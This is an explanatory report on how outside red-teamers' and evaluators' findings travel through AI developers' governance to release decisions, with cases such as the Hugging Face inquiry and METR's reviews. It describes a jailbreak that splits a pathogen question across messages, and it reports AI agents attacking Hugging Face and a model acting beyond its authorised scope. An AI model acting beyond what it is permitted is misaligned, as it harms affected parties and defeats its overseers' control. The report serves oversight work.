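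For an earlier review, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text of its report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. METR (2026) assessed the redactions on four criteria, including their scope, and tried to indicate where its own conclusions drew on non-public evidence. In May it reviewed another Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) objected, among other things, to the sample size and framing of a survey Anthropic had relied on. An evaluator could therefore already publish an unwelcome verdict on Anthropic several months before the company introduced its tiers.

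Readers can learn from a redaction statement whether the missing material matters. The Frontier Risk Report states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. But METR decided what counted as important, and some details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. A fuller statement would give the number of redactions, the reason for each, and the conclusions they weaken.

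### The Hugging Face inquiry

The best-known test of these arrangements is the inquiry into how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July 2026. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, carried it out at OpenAI's offices and published their report in August. OpenAI first allowed them two days on site, then invited them back twice to look at more data and run more experiments.

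Critics argued that the inquiry was not independent, because OpenAI could redact the report and could decline to invite the same people to investigate the next incident. They also objected that it covered only 7 to 13 July and seven fixed questions, which left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. The investigators couldn't query the unreleased model that was mainly responsible, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, reportedly even for its own researchers. They relied for much of the analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a small part in the incident.

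The investigators responded by disclosing many of these limits themselves. Their report explains the access they had and the extra visits. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the AI agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. METR has been just as open about the limits of its other work for developers.

The critics rely on what OpenAI could have done to the text, and they don't identify a conclusion that it changed. But OpenAI had less need to edit the conclusions when it had already limited the dates, the questions and the time available. Anyone who negotiates a similar inquiry should spend at least as much effort on who sets the questions as on who approves the final draft. It would also help to agree beforehand that the investigators can follow the evidence outside the original dates if they give a written reason.

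### A line to the board

Transluce still has the clearest route to a board, through OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive its unredacted findings. This is particularly valuable because the agreement with OpenAI prevents Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The committee should hear about anything alarming that Transluce finds in those models.

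The escalation clause could still be stronger. As Transluce summarises it, the clause starts from disagreements about access, redactions or other conditions of the work, then allows Transluce to raise "concerns" with the committee if the earlier steps are insufficient. It is unclear whether these include concerns about a release decision, so a tester who copies the clause should add that they do. The tester should also be able to skip the earlier steps when a release is days away, and the committee should have to acknowledge what it receives.

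Other evaluators may have something similar. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a section on oversight and dispute resolution in its protocols for embedded assessors. Channel NewsAsia's account of Anthropic's tiers gives some detail on access and publication but mentions no route to Anthropic's directors. Its summary of METR's October proposal, which concentrates on what the evaluator can learn and publish, doesn't mention one either. Published findings do reach directors eventually, but perhaps too late for them to affect the release.

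A simpler request that individual red-teamers can make is for the name and email address of one person who doesn't report to the head of the testing programme, such as a lawyer or the secretary to the board committee. Labenz had to find a director through friends of friends.

### Payment and termination

Payment terms matter most when a tester reports bad news. OpenAI's promise that payment never depends on the result is the minimum to ask for. Even Transluce, which takes no fee, relies on OpenAI for computing power, devices and a place to work. The Hugging Face investigators estimated that they used about $400,000 worth of model time at OpenAI's expense. Just as a paid evaluator would agree the fee in advance, an unpaid one should therefore agree the computing budget, so that the company can't quietly cut it halfway through.

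Evaluators say much less about termination in what they have published about their agreements. Transluce's list of terms doesn't include it. The closest provision in METR's four-company study was the silent exit, which protected only the companies. A fixed period, such as Apollo's four months, gives the tester some security, but only if the company must give a reason for ending it early.

A developer can also punish a tester by not renewing the arrangement. SecureBio hopes for more access after its current review, and Transluce and OpenAI have agreed that they intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, though the details are still open. The developers don't need to threaten anyone, because the evaluators know that the next agreement depends on the developer's goodwill. A contract can't remove this pressure entirely, but it can require the developer to give written reasons for ending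 the arrangement early and to have someone outside the testing programme make that decision. It can also preserve the tester's right to deliver a final report to the board contact after losing access. These terms are recommendations, and no developer is known to have accepted them.

### Testers without an agreement

Many people find dangerous behaviour in AI models as ordinary users, with no contract beyond the terms of service. Those terms often forbid the prompts a red-teamer has to try, so reporting a flaw may mean admitting to a breach.

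*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also protect these researchers from having their accounts suspended. The second commitment is needed because a company can end someone's research without suing them, by closing their account.

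The idea came from computer security, where researchers who look for software flaws have long had reporting systems, some legal protection and sometimes cash rewards. Many speakers at an October 2024 workshop wanted similar protection for AI testers, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024). Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, complained there that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". She warned that the comparison with software has limits, because AI systems behave probabilistically and it is hard to determine how they cause harm.

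*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard form for flaw reports and rules of conduct for the researchers who submit them. It asked developers to run disclosure programmes that include a safe harbour. It also called for shared infrastructure to pass each report to every company it might concern, since a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

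These proposals would make it safer to report a finding, and a standard form would make it harder for a company to lose one. They would do less for a tester like Labenz, who already had permission to test and a place to submit his prompts. His concern was about the company's plans, and a flaw report has no obvious space for that. A safe harbour also doesn't override a non-disclosure agreement, so testers with a contract need the protection written into it.

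### Checklist for a tester's agreement

Before starting work, a tester should have written answers to these questions:

- Can I discuss confidential information with a lawyer, an adviser and a named director? Can I show them this agreement?
- Which models, records and dates can I examine, and on what grounds can the company withhold something? Can I publish a list of the requests it refused?
- May I report a problem that I notice outside the agreed scope?
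- Which employees can I talk to without a manager present, and will the company find out who told me what?
- If I need an attestation and the company refuses, can I still take the information to the board?
- Who is my contact outside the testing programme, and how soon must that person reply? Can I go straight to them if a release is close?
- Does the company have to approve my report, or can it only redact it? Which categories can it redact, and may I say publicly that a redaction weakens a conclusion?
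- Who on the board receives the unredacted version, and will they receive it before the release decision?
- Are my fee and computing budget fixed, whatever I find?
- Who can end my access early? Do they have to give reasons, and can I still send a final report to my board contact?

A tester who can't get all of these terms should prioritize the exception for a named director and the right to use it after access ends. Those two terms let a concern reach the board even if the other clauses are weak.

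## Taking a finding from the test to the release decision

Even a tester with excellent terms will normally first raise a concern through the ordinary route, which runs from the programme staff and the safety team to the executives and the board. Large developers describe their versions of this route in published safety frameworks, which also set out how capable a model may become before the company must add safeguards.

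### Writing up the finding

When Labenz reported in 2022 that the safety version of GPT-4 failed, OpenAI staff couldn't reproduce the result and asked whether he was using the right model. A tester can prevent much of this confusion by recording the model version, the date, every prompt in order, the full answers, any tools the model could use, and the settings that control how much answers vary.

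The version of the model matters because testers often see several. According to OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), more than 100 outside red-teamers worked on GPT-4o over several months, using snapshots from different stages of its training and safety work. A trick that works on one snapshot may fail on the next, so staff who don't know which snapshot the tester used can't tell whether they have fixed the problem or are looking at a different version.

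The record should also give the number of attempts, including those the model refused, because language models usually answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose a trick gets past a safeguard in 10% of attempts, each independent of the others. A reviewer who tries it five times has a 59% chance (0.9 to the power of 5) of seeing only refusals, and may conclude that the tester made a mistake. The reviewer would need 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the trick work at least once. Even 30 refusals in a row only rule out, with 95% confidence, success rates above about 10%, and a much lower rate could matter in a product with millions of users.

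A tester who also has a concern about the release should state it in a separate sentence of the write-up, such as "I think the company should delay the launch until it has fixed this." Staff can then check the finding without agreeing with the concern, and nobody can later claim that the tester raised only a technical point.

### Rating and reviewing it

OpenAI told the G7 that it rates risks by their likelihood and potential impact, then accepts some, reduces others and treats the rest as unacceptable. It said it responds to unacceptable risks by redesigning the system, escalating the problem or avoiding the activity. It also said that some harms are hard to quantify and that it relies on expert judgement for these.

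The rating of a finding about dangerous knowledge depends heavily on how much the model adds to what a person could already do. How alarming an answer sounds is a poor guide to this, because an alarming answer may contain only standard textbook material and a dull one may solve the step where most people get stuck. The red-teamer is often best placed to tell the difference, since companies recruit outsiders for expertise their own staff lack. The write-up should therefore explain the rating as well as give it.

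Model developers, product teams and risk reviewers are among those who examine test results at OpenAI. They prioritise their response by impact, feasibility and how the risk compares with the company's thresholds. Considering feasibility makes sense when ordering repairs, but it can mislead people deciding on a release. A severe flaw that nobody knows how to fix is a better reason to delay than one that staff can fix in an afternoon, yet it may rank lower. A tester should ask for the severity rating separately from the repair priority.

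Staff handle many findings themselves by retraining the model, changing its instructions or adding a safeguard to the product, and executives may never hear about the original problem. That is usually fine if someone, preferably the person who found the flaw, repeats the test after the fix.

### OpenAI's decision rules

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. OpenAI can deploy a model that reaches the "High" level in a category such as biology or cybersecurity only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. At the "Critical" level, it needs such safeguards even to continue developing the model.

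The second version of the framework, from April 2025, gives the review to a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff. The group reads a Capabilities Report on what the model can do and a Safeguards Report on how well the protections work, then sends a recommendation to the company's leadership. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face incident, so a tester should check for a newer version before relying on these details.

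The advisory group therefore can't stop a release by itself, but the board can, because the framework lets it reverse a decision or order a different course. The board's Safety and Security Committee can also observe the process, review decisions and demand reports. But the right to demand reports is most useful to directors who already suspect a problem, and the framework doesn't require management to tell them that a tester disagreed.

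It also doesn't require anyone to forward the tester's own words. The advisory group may choose to seek an opinion from independent experts, which then becomes part of the evidence. OpenAI includes outside assessors' findings in the system cards it publishes with its models "where possible and relevant", so the company decides which findings appear. The committee will receive Transluce's full findings because Transluce negotiated this in its own agreement.

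### Anthropic's decision rules

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy around periodic risk reports, in which it argues for its view of how dangerous its models are and whether its precautions are adequate. Another version took effect in July (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The executive in charge of the policy is the responsible scaling officer, currently co-founder Sam McCandlish.

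Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who can appoint a majority of its directors. Under the May 2025 version of the policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decided together whether to deploy a model. Before deploying it, they had to send the board and the Trust their decision, the company's report on the model's capabilities, and the internal and external feedback on it.

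On paper this was a stronger rule than OpenAI's, because directors received outside criticism without having to ask for it. But the company only had to tell the directors and trustees; it didn't need their consent for the release. The rule also covered only feedback on the company's report, so a red-teamer who hadn't been asked to comment on that report couldn't rely on it. This wording predates the February rewrite, so a tester should check what the current policy requires.

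Anthropic has let outside dissent reach the public largely intact. In October 2025 it released a pilot risk report together with an internal review and an independent one by METR (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*). In May 2026 METR found that a later report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and published two versions of its review. The second took account of changes that Anthropic planned to make, which METR expected to appear in the public report. Any director could compare the two versions and see what the criticism had changed.

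These reviews tend to arrive late, though. The August 2026 report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July. METR published its reviews of two sections on 20 October and 5 November, about 14 and 16 weeks after that date. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviews published after a release decision can't inform it, though they can improve the next risk report.

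### Google DeepMind's decision rules

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra precautions. Staff run tests meant to give early warning that a model is approaching one of these levels. Under the September 2025 version, a model that reaches a level needs a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company can make the model generally available only after an internal governance body judges the safety case adequate.

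The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework gave examples of bodies that might decide on a release, including the company's AGI Safety Council and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. An outsider can't tell from this which one would decide on a particular model, or what happens if they disagree. The framework assigns no specific step to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and has no rule for forwarding an outside tester's dissent.

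| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (May 2025, since rewritten) | Google DeepMind (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Safety Advisory Group | Internal and outside experts comment on the company's report | Internal governance bodies |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | The governance body that judges the safety case |
| Who can overrule | The board | The board, through its general powers | The framework names nobody |
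| What directors receive | A view of the process, and reports on request | The decision, the report and the feedback, before deployment; the Trust receives them too | Nothing specified |
| Does a tester's dissent reach them unedited? | No rule requires it | Only feedback on the report, with no promise about editing | No rule requires it |

### An invented finding at OpenAI

Suppose a microbiologist is testing an unreleased OpenAI model, which the company already treats as having High capability in biology. The model refuses a direct question about growing a dangerous pathogen. When she splits the question across three messages and presents it as a problem with laboratory equipment, the model answers in 14 of 20 attempts. She thinks the answer would save a trained person several weeks of work.

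She writes the first document, a finding record with her prompts, the model's answers and the model version. At the end she recommends that OpenAI not release this version until it has fixed the problem. The programme staff rerun the prompts, get a similar result, open an entry in their issue tracker and rate the finding severe. The framework doesn't prescribe either document, so their form depends on how the team works.

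The safety team then adds a filter that looks for questions split across messages. In a new test, the trick works once in 20 attempts. The Capabilities Report doesn't change, because the model knows as much as before, but the team writes in the Safeguards Report that the filter has reduced the trick's success rate from 70% to 5%.

The sentence is accurate, but it doesn't mention that with one success in 20 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1% to about 25%. It also leaves out how much help the answer would give, and that the person who found the flaw advised against the release. These details can be lost without anyone acting in bad faith, because the report may summarise several dozen such tests.

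The Safety Advisory Group reads both reports and writes a recommendation, perhaps to release the model with extra monitoring. The chief executive's written decision comes next and should record the remaining risk he has accepted, but he can't weigh an objection he hasn't seen. The Safety and Security Committee may read the recommendation or hear a briefing. When the model comes out, the company publishes a system card, which may cover the finding in half a sentence or omit it.

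The microbiologist can do most to prevent this while the safety team is still writing the Safeguards Report. She can ask to see the passage about her finding, run the trick another hundred times against the new filter, and ask that her original record go to the advisory group as an annex. She could also propose that the group hear from her as one of its independent experts. OpenAI isn't known to guarantee red-teamers any of this, but adding a one-page annex would take very little work.

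### The GPT-4 test in India

The route works only if someone submits the model for review. In 2022, Microsoft, which was OpenAI's main investor and had early access to its models, tested GPT-4 in India as part of a new version of its search engine, Bing. The two companies had a joint safety board to approve such deployments, but it had not approved this one.

OpenAI's directors learned of the missing approval by accident. According to the journalist Keach Hagey in *The Optimist* (2025), an employee brought it up with one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which management had not mentioned it. The test became public in June 2024, when Kevin Roose reported it in the New York Times, citing a former OpenAI employee. Microsoft at first denied it and then reversed itself, according to a letter the Office of Senator Warren (2024) sent to Altman that August.

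This case is worse than a weak review because the model reached users in India before the safety board had made a decision. The same letter raised an employee's warning that OpenAI had rushed the safety work on GPT-4o, but staff had at least done some work that others could criticise. If nobody asks for approval, there may be no recommendation for an executive to reject or a director to read, and the lack of paperwork can make it look as if there was no problem.

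A company can keep launches from bypassing review in two ways. It can define deployment to include limited trials and tests by partners, so that calling a launch an experiment doesn't exempt it. It can also set up its systems so that partners can't access a new model until the review body has signed off. The second is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a busy product team remembering the rule.

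It isn't clear who at either company knew that the approval was missing, whether they skipped it deliberately, or whether the safety board had seen any of the red team's findings by then. Senator Warren's office sent OpenAI questions that would be good to put to any developer. It asked for a list of every case in which a product had bypassed the safety process, and for a flowchart of who could veto a release and who could overrule the veto. It also asked how capable a model had to be before it needed the safety board's approval.

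### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most capable model, in October 2026, but shelved the release in late September. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Reuters reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, meaning that it sometimes did things its users or testers had not permitted (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

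This is the clearest recent case in which a finding stopped a release at a leading developer. The tests took place before the launch, and OpenAI gave up a planned product because of the results. But the decision came only two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, when another model exceeding its permissions would have been especially embarrassing. The same result might not have stopped a launch a year earlier.

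We also can't tell from the outcome how the route worked. The chief executive may have accepted a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group against the release, or he may have decided before the group finished its review. Directors may have insisted on shelving the release or heard about the decision afterwards. Shelving a public release doesn't necessarily stop employees from using a model, and Apollo has argued that some of the worst risks may come from models used only inside the company. OpenAI could clear up much of this by publishing when each body received the results and what it recommended, without describing the tests in any detail.

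### METR and Anthropic's threshold

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic had to judge whether its models had crossed a threshold in its own policy for how much AI is speeding up AI development. According to Cotra's summary of the July version, Anthropic meets the threshold if two conditions hold. The company must observe or expect its models' capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is automated research rather than extra computing power or some other input.

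In the public version of the report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. METR also read the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic put its central estimate there just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

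METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is an early warning. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by the time Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. A company that is late to recognise that its models have crossed the threshold may still be safe for the moment, but it has less time to prepare for more dangerous models.

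On the same day, METR published a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR had examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how Anthropic trained them, and internal surveys, and had interviewed about 15 staff members. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

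The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It attributed roughly 80% of the current speed-up to AI, but called this a subjective estimate.

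These figures are not enough to determine whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. The policy uses the fastest sustained rate from the earlier period as its baseline, whereas METR used a 19-month average that included a relatively slow stretch. A faster baseline would lower the ratio. But the policy requires only that AI is plausibly responsible, and METR's evidence seems to meet that condition comfortably. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, though she had not seen the unredacted study.

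Few others can check the answer. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up, which would add to the risk METR was worried about. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, KSL reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

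His reply shows that Anthropic itself settles this kind of disagreement. As responsible scaling officer, McCandlish runs the policy that METR says Anthropic may have triggered. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood against the policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR can contest that analysis in public but can't overrule it. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to change or ignore a threshold when crossing it looks harmless, but also to act on an obvious danger that hasn't technically crossed one. He would rather they honoured the thresholds in both cases. He is surely right about thresholds meant as early warnings, because they are supposed to go off while the situation still looks harmless.

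Anthropic's directors had some notice of the issue. Earlier that week, the company had disclosed in the registration document for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. US law requires a majority of a company's directors to sign such a document. But we can't tell from their signatures whether they had read the private risk report in August or only the public one, in which Anthropic had left out that it might already have passed a factor of two.

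## Why warnings weaken on the way up

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic left out a doubt that it had expressed in the private version. A tester's warning can lose urgency in a similar way as it moves up a company, even if nobody lies, because everyone who summarises it has some reason to shorten it, soften it or delay it slightly.

### What people at each level stand to lose

An individual red-teamer usually has little money at stake. Most of the GPT-4 testers whom Murgia interviewed earned no more than about $4,000 for the whole job. Access to unreleased models matters more, because people who study the dangers of AI need it for their work, and if they get a reputation for being difficult, other developers might stop inviting them too. Contractors, though, may depend on red-teaming for their whole income.

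Employees can lose far more, because developers often pay them partly in shares they earn over several years and may forfeit if they leave early. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that pay packages for the most sought-after researchers have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. But people this hard to replace also have power over their employers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees told Curi they had helped push the company towards working with lawmakers on regulation, and an OpenAI investor told her that AI chief executives must prioritise safety to keep their best researchers.

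So executives do listen to some of their staff. But Curi's examples are about donations and legislation, which researchers can campaign about in public, while a warning about an unreleased model is confidential. Contractors who grade answers have little leverage in either case.

An evaluator has to think about its next agreement with a developer, which can discourage it from criticizing that developer. Even METR, which takes no fees, has admitted to feeling this pressure, and an evaluator that depends on developers' fees has a stronger reason to soften its findings. Its staff may also sincerely believe that a mild report this year will get them better access next year, and that the access will do more good than a harsh report would.

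The programme manager and the safety team work towards a launch date. If they pass on a serious warning that proves mistaken, colleagues will know within days who caused the delay. Holding back a correct warning may lead to harm only months later, and other people will share the blame. A manager who judges these mistakes by how they would affect her personally will pass on too little, even if she cares about safety. If she also planned the tests, a late discovery reflects badly on her own work.

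Executives weigh the risk against what their competitors are doing. A company that delays a release can lose customers and its technical lead, as Inc. Russia pointed out in November 2026. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic also argue that China could overtake American companies if the United States held back, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026). An executive who believes this sees delay as a danger in itself, and may demand stronger evidence for a warning than for a reassurance.

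Directors are less involved in the launch, but few want to seem obstructive. A part-time director who asks for a postponement is challenging people who know the technology better, using papers those people wrote. If the danger never appears, nobody can tell whether the delay prevented it or was unnecessary. It is easier to ask whether management is comfortable with the remaining risk. This is an inference from directors' position, and the research on silence discussed next is about other people.

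### Reluctance to deliver bad news

People dislike delivering bad news even when they have nothing to lose by it. Psychologists call this the mum effect. *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes one of the first tests, which Rosen and Tesser ran in 1970. While each of 36 participants worked on a dummy task, an experimenter came in and announced that another participant, who was absent, should call home for some good or bad news. An actor playing the absent person then arrived. All but one participant told the actor that there was a message. When the news was good, 82% also said so, but when it was bad, only 26% did, even after the actor asked if they knew anything else about the call.

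Almost everyone passed on the message, but most left out the part that would upset the listener. A manager does much the same when he tells executives that the red team "raised some issues" and describes them only in an appendix.

In 1972 Tesser, Rosen and Conlee tested whether people's willingness to pass on news depended on who was listening. When the listener was a bystander, 85% of participants said that a call had come and whether the news was good or bad. When the listener was the person the news concerned, everyone passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. At an AI company, a failed safeguard is bad news for the staff who must fix it before the launch, while a director is more like the bystander. Testers may therefore speak more frankly to a director than to the people who run the programme.

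Embarrassment probably doesn't fully explain the reluctance to pass on bad news. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* reports an experiment in which researchers left postcards, as if lost, on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. People returned fewer of the cards that carried bad news, even though they didn't know the recipient. This happened only when the message was important, and it didn't happen in Madrid. An anonymous reporting form may therefore reduce the reluctance without removing it.

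None of the people in these experiments had a professional duty to pass the news on. Red-teamers are employed to find bad news, and many take pride in it. Head and colleagues had 35 students play middle managers and told them to pass budget decisions on to their staff. The researchers expected the students to use memos to avoid announcing refusals in person, but the students chose to announce them face to face more often than by phone or memo. They had been told to deliver every decision, so this doesn't refute the mum effect, but it does suggest that people handle bad news differently when delivering it is part of their role. The mum effect is probably weakest in red-teamers and stronger in managers whose main job is to get a product out.

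### Silence at work

AI testers may freely report a finding, such as a flaw in a model, but keep quiet about the wider concern it raises. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees from consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Thirty-four had at some point felt unable to tell a boss about an issue they thought important. About a quarter of the interviewees said they could speak only to certain people or about certain issues. Most of these could discuss a specific task or project but not a wider problem with the organisation.

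Most interviewees gave several reasons for their silence, and most of these have a counterpart in AI testing.

| Reason for silence | Share of interviewees | Likely counterpart in AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Own inexperience or low rank | 32.5% | A red-teamer with a few hours on the model doubts her own judgement |
| Fear of a negative label, such as "troublemaker" | 30% | Staff stop inviting her to new projects |
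| Damage to relationships | 27.5% | She needs the same staff for access and information |
| Futility | 25% | She never heard what happened to her earlier reports |
| Retaliation | 22.5% | Removal, or an agreement the developer doesn't renew |
| Harm to someone else | 20% | A colleague built the safeguard that failed |

Retaliation ranks fairly low on this list, so a company could protect its testers perfectly and still hear little from them if they think nobody will act. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* (2014) describes a later study by Morrison and two other researchers that also identified feeling powerless as a root cause of silence.

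Silence also spreads among colleagues. Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 thought that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. Some had learned to be careful by watching how managers treated others, so a company that visibly removes one tester can discourage others it never threatened.

Milliken and colleagues recruited their interviewees from part-time MBA classes at one university and asked about any occasion when they had felt unable to speak up. The figure of 34 out of 40 therefore doesn't measure what fraction of warnings people suppress. Staff at AI companies also seem unusually outspoken, since more than a thousand signed July's open letter. The interviewees' reasons for staying silent probably apply to AI testing better than the percentages do, and they fit contractors and outside testers better than star researchers.

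### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the booster rocket contractor, had feared that cold would stop the rubber O-rings from sealing the rockets' joints. The company first advised NASA in writing not to launch below 53°F (12°C). According to the Online Ethics Center, the engineers had convinced a Thiokol manager, but he reversed himself in a teleconference under pressure from NASA and his own company. A NASA manager on the call did not report the engineers' concerns to other NASA officials.

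The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the people who decided to launch did not know about the written advice against launching, the recent history of problems with the booster joint, or the engineers' continued objections after their managers had changed position. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. It also found that NASA had for years minimised the joint problems in briefings and reports to management, even as the problems grew. *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre that managed the boosters, summarises the verdict as being that managers there and at Thiokol, the contractor, failed to inform senior officials or to reduce the risk promptly.

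AI companies could easily repeat the mistake of reporting a settled position when the experts still disagree. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 doesn't require management to tell directors that a tester objected. Management could write in the board papers that "the tester has seen the fix and still advises against release", which would give directors the kind of information the shuttle officials didn't receive.

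Challenger is a poor guide to how often such warnings are right, though. People study it because the shuttle was lost, and one loss doesn't show how many flights went well after an engineer had objected. The Thiokol engineers could also point to a temperature and a part that might fail. But an AI tester may be worried about misuse over many months, or about a model that doesn't exist yet, so a director could hear the whole warning and still not know what to do.

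### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on evaluators' incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in India that requires highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant normally chooses and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, about half of the plants, chosen at random, followed new rules:

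- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, without announcing their visits.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more.

Audits under the old system were very unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, too little to cover the required measurements at most of them. In the sample that engineers checked, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, an air pollutant, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors were inventing data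 to show plants as narrowly compliant.

Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance, and the new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution under the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on attracting more honest firms. The plants responded by polluting less, and the dirtiest ones made the largest reductions.

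The researchers tested the changes as one package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed, although other evidence in the study suggests that the bonus for accuracy helped. They argue that the changes work best together, because higher pay does little if nobody checks the readings, and checks are a weak incentive while an auditor can still win clients by being lenient. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, with 39% of auditors' particulate readings still falling just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

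This result would probably point in the same direction in AI testing, but its size would almost certainly differ. Auditors and plants in Gujarat said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. METR accepts no payment and has published unwelcome verdicts on Anthropic, so AI testing starts from a far more honest baseline. But even when an evaluator refuses a fee, the developer still chooses it and controls its access, and usually nobody repeats the work. Under rules closer to Gujarat's, someone other than management would choose the evaluator and pay a second one to repeat some of the tests.

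AI safety tests would be harder to repeat than emissions tests in Gujarat, where an engineer could return to the same chimney within days and compare the result with a legal limit. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied so much with how METR counted cheating that two honest evaluators could easily disagree. Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant or cut off its electricity, which gave owners a reason to act on an accurate report, but an AI developer may face no such penalty.

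### What survives four levels

Even modest losses at each level compound. Suppose a contractor's warning has to pass through a team leader at the agency, the programme manager, the safety team and an executive before it reaches the board safety committee. If each has an independent 80% chance of passing it on intact (an invented figure), the chance that it reaches the committee intact is 0.8 to the power of 4, or 41%.

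If the company adds a direct line to the committee that works half the time, independently of the ordinary route, a warning is lost only when both routes fail. The probability of that is 0.59 × 0.5, or about 30%, so the warning arrives about 70% of the time. Making every level 90% reliable would help slightly less.

| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Chance that the warning arrives intact |
|---|---|
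| Four levels, each 80% reliable | 41% |
| Four levels, each 90% reliable | 66% |
| Four levels at 80%, plus an independent line that works half the time | 70% |
| The same, but the line leads to the executive, who passes on 80% of what arrives by either route | 60% |
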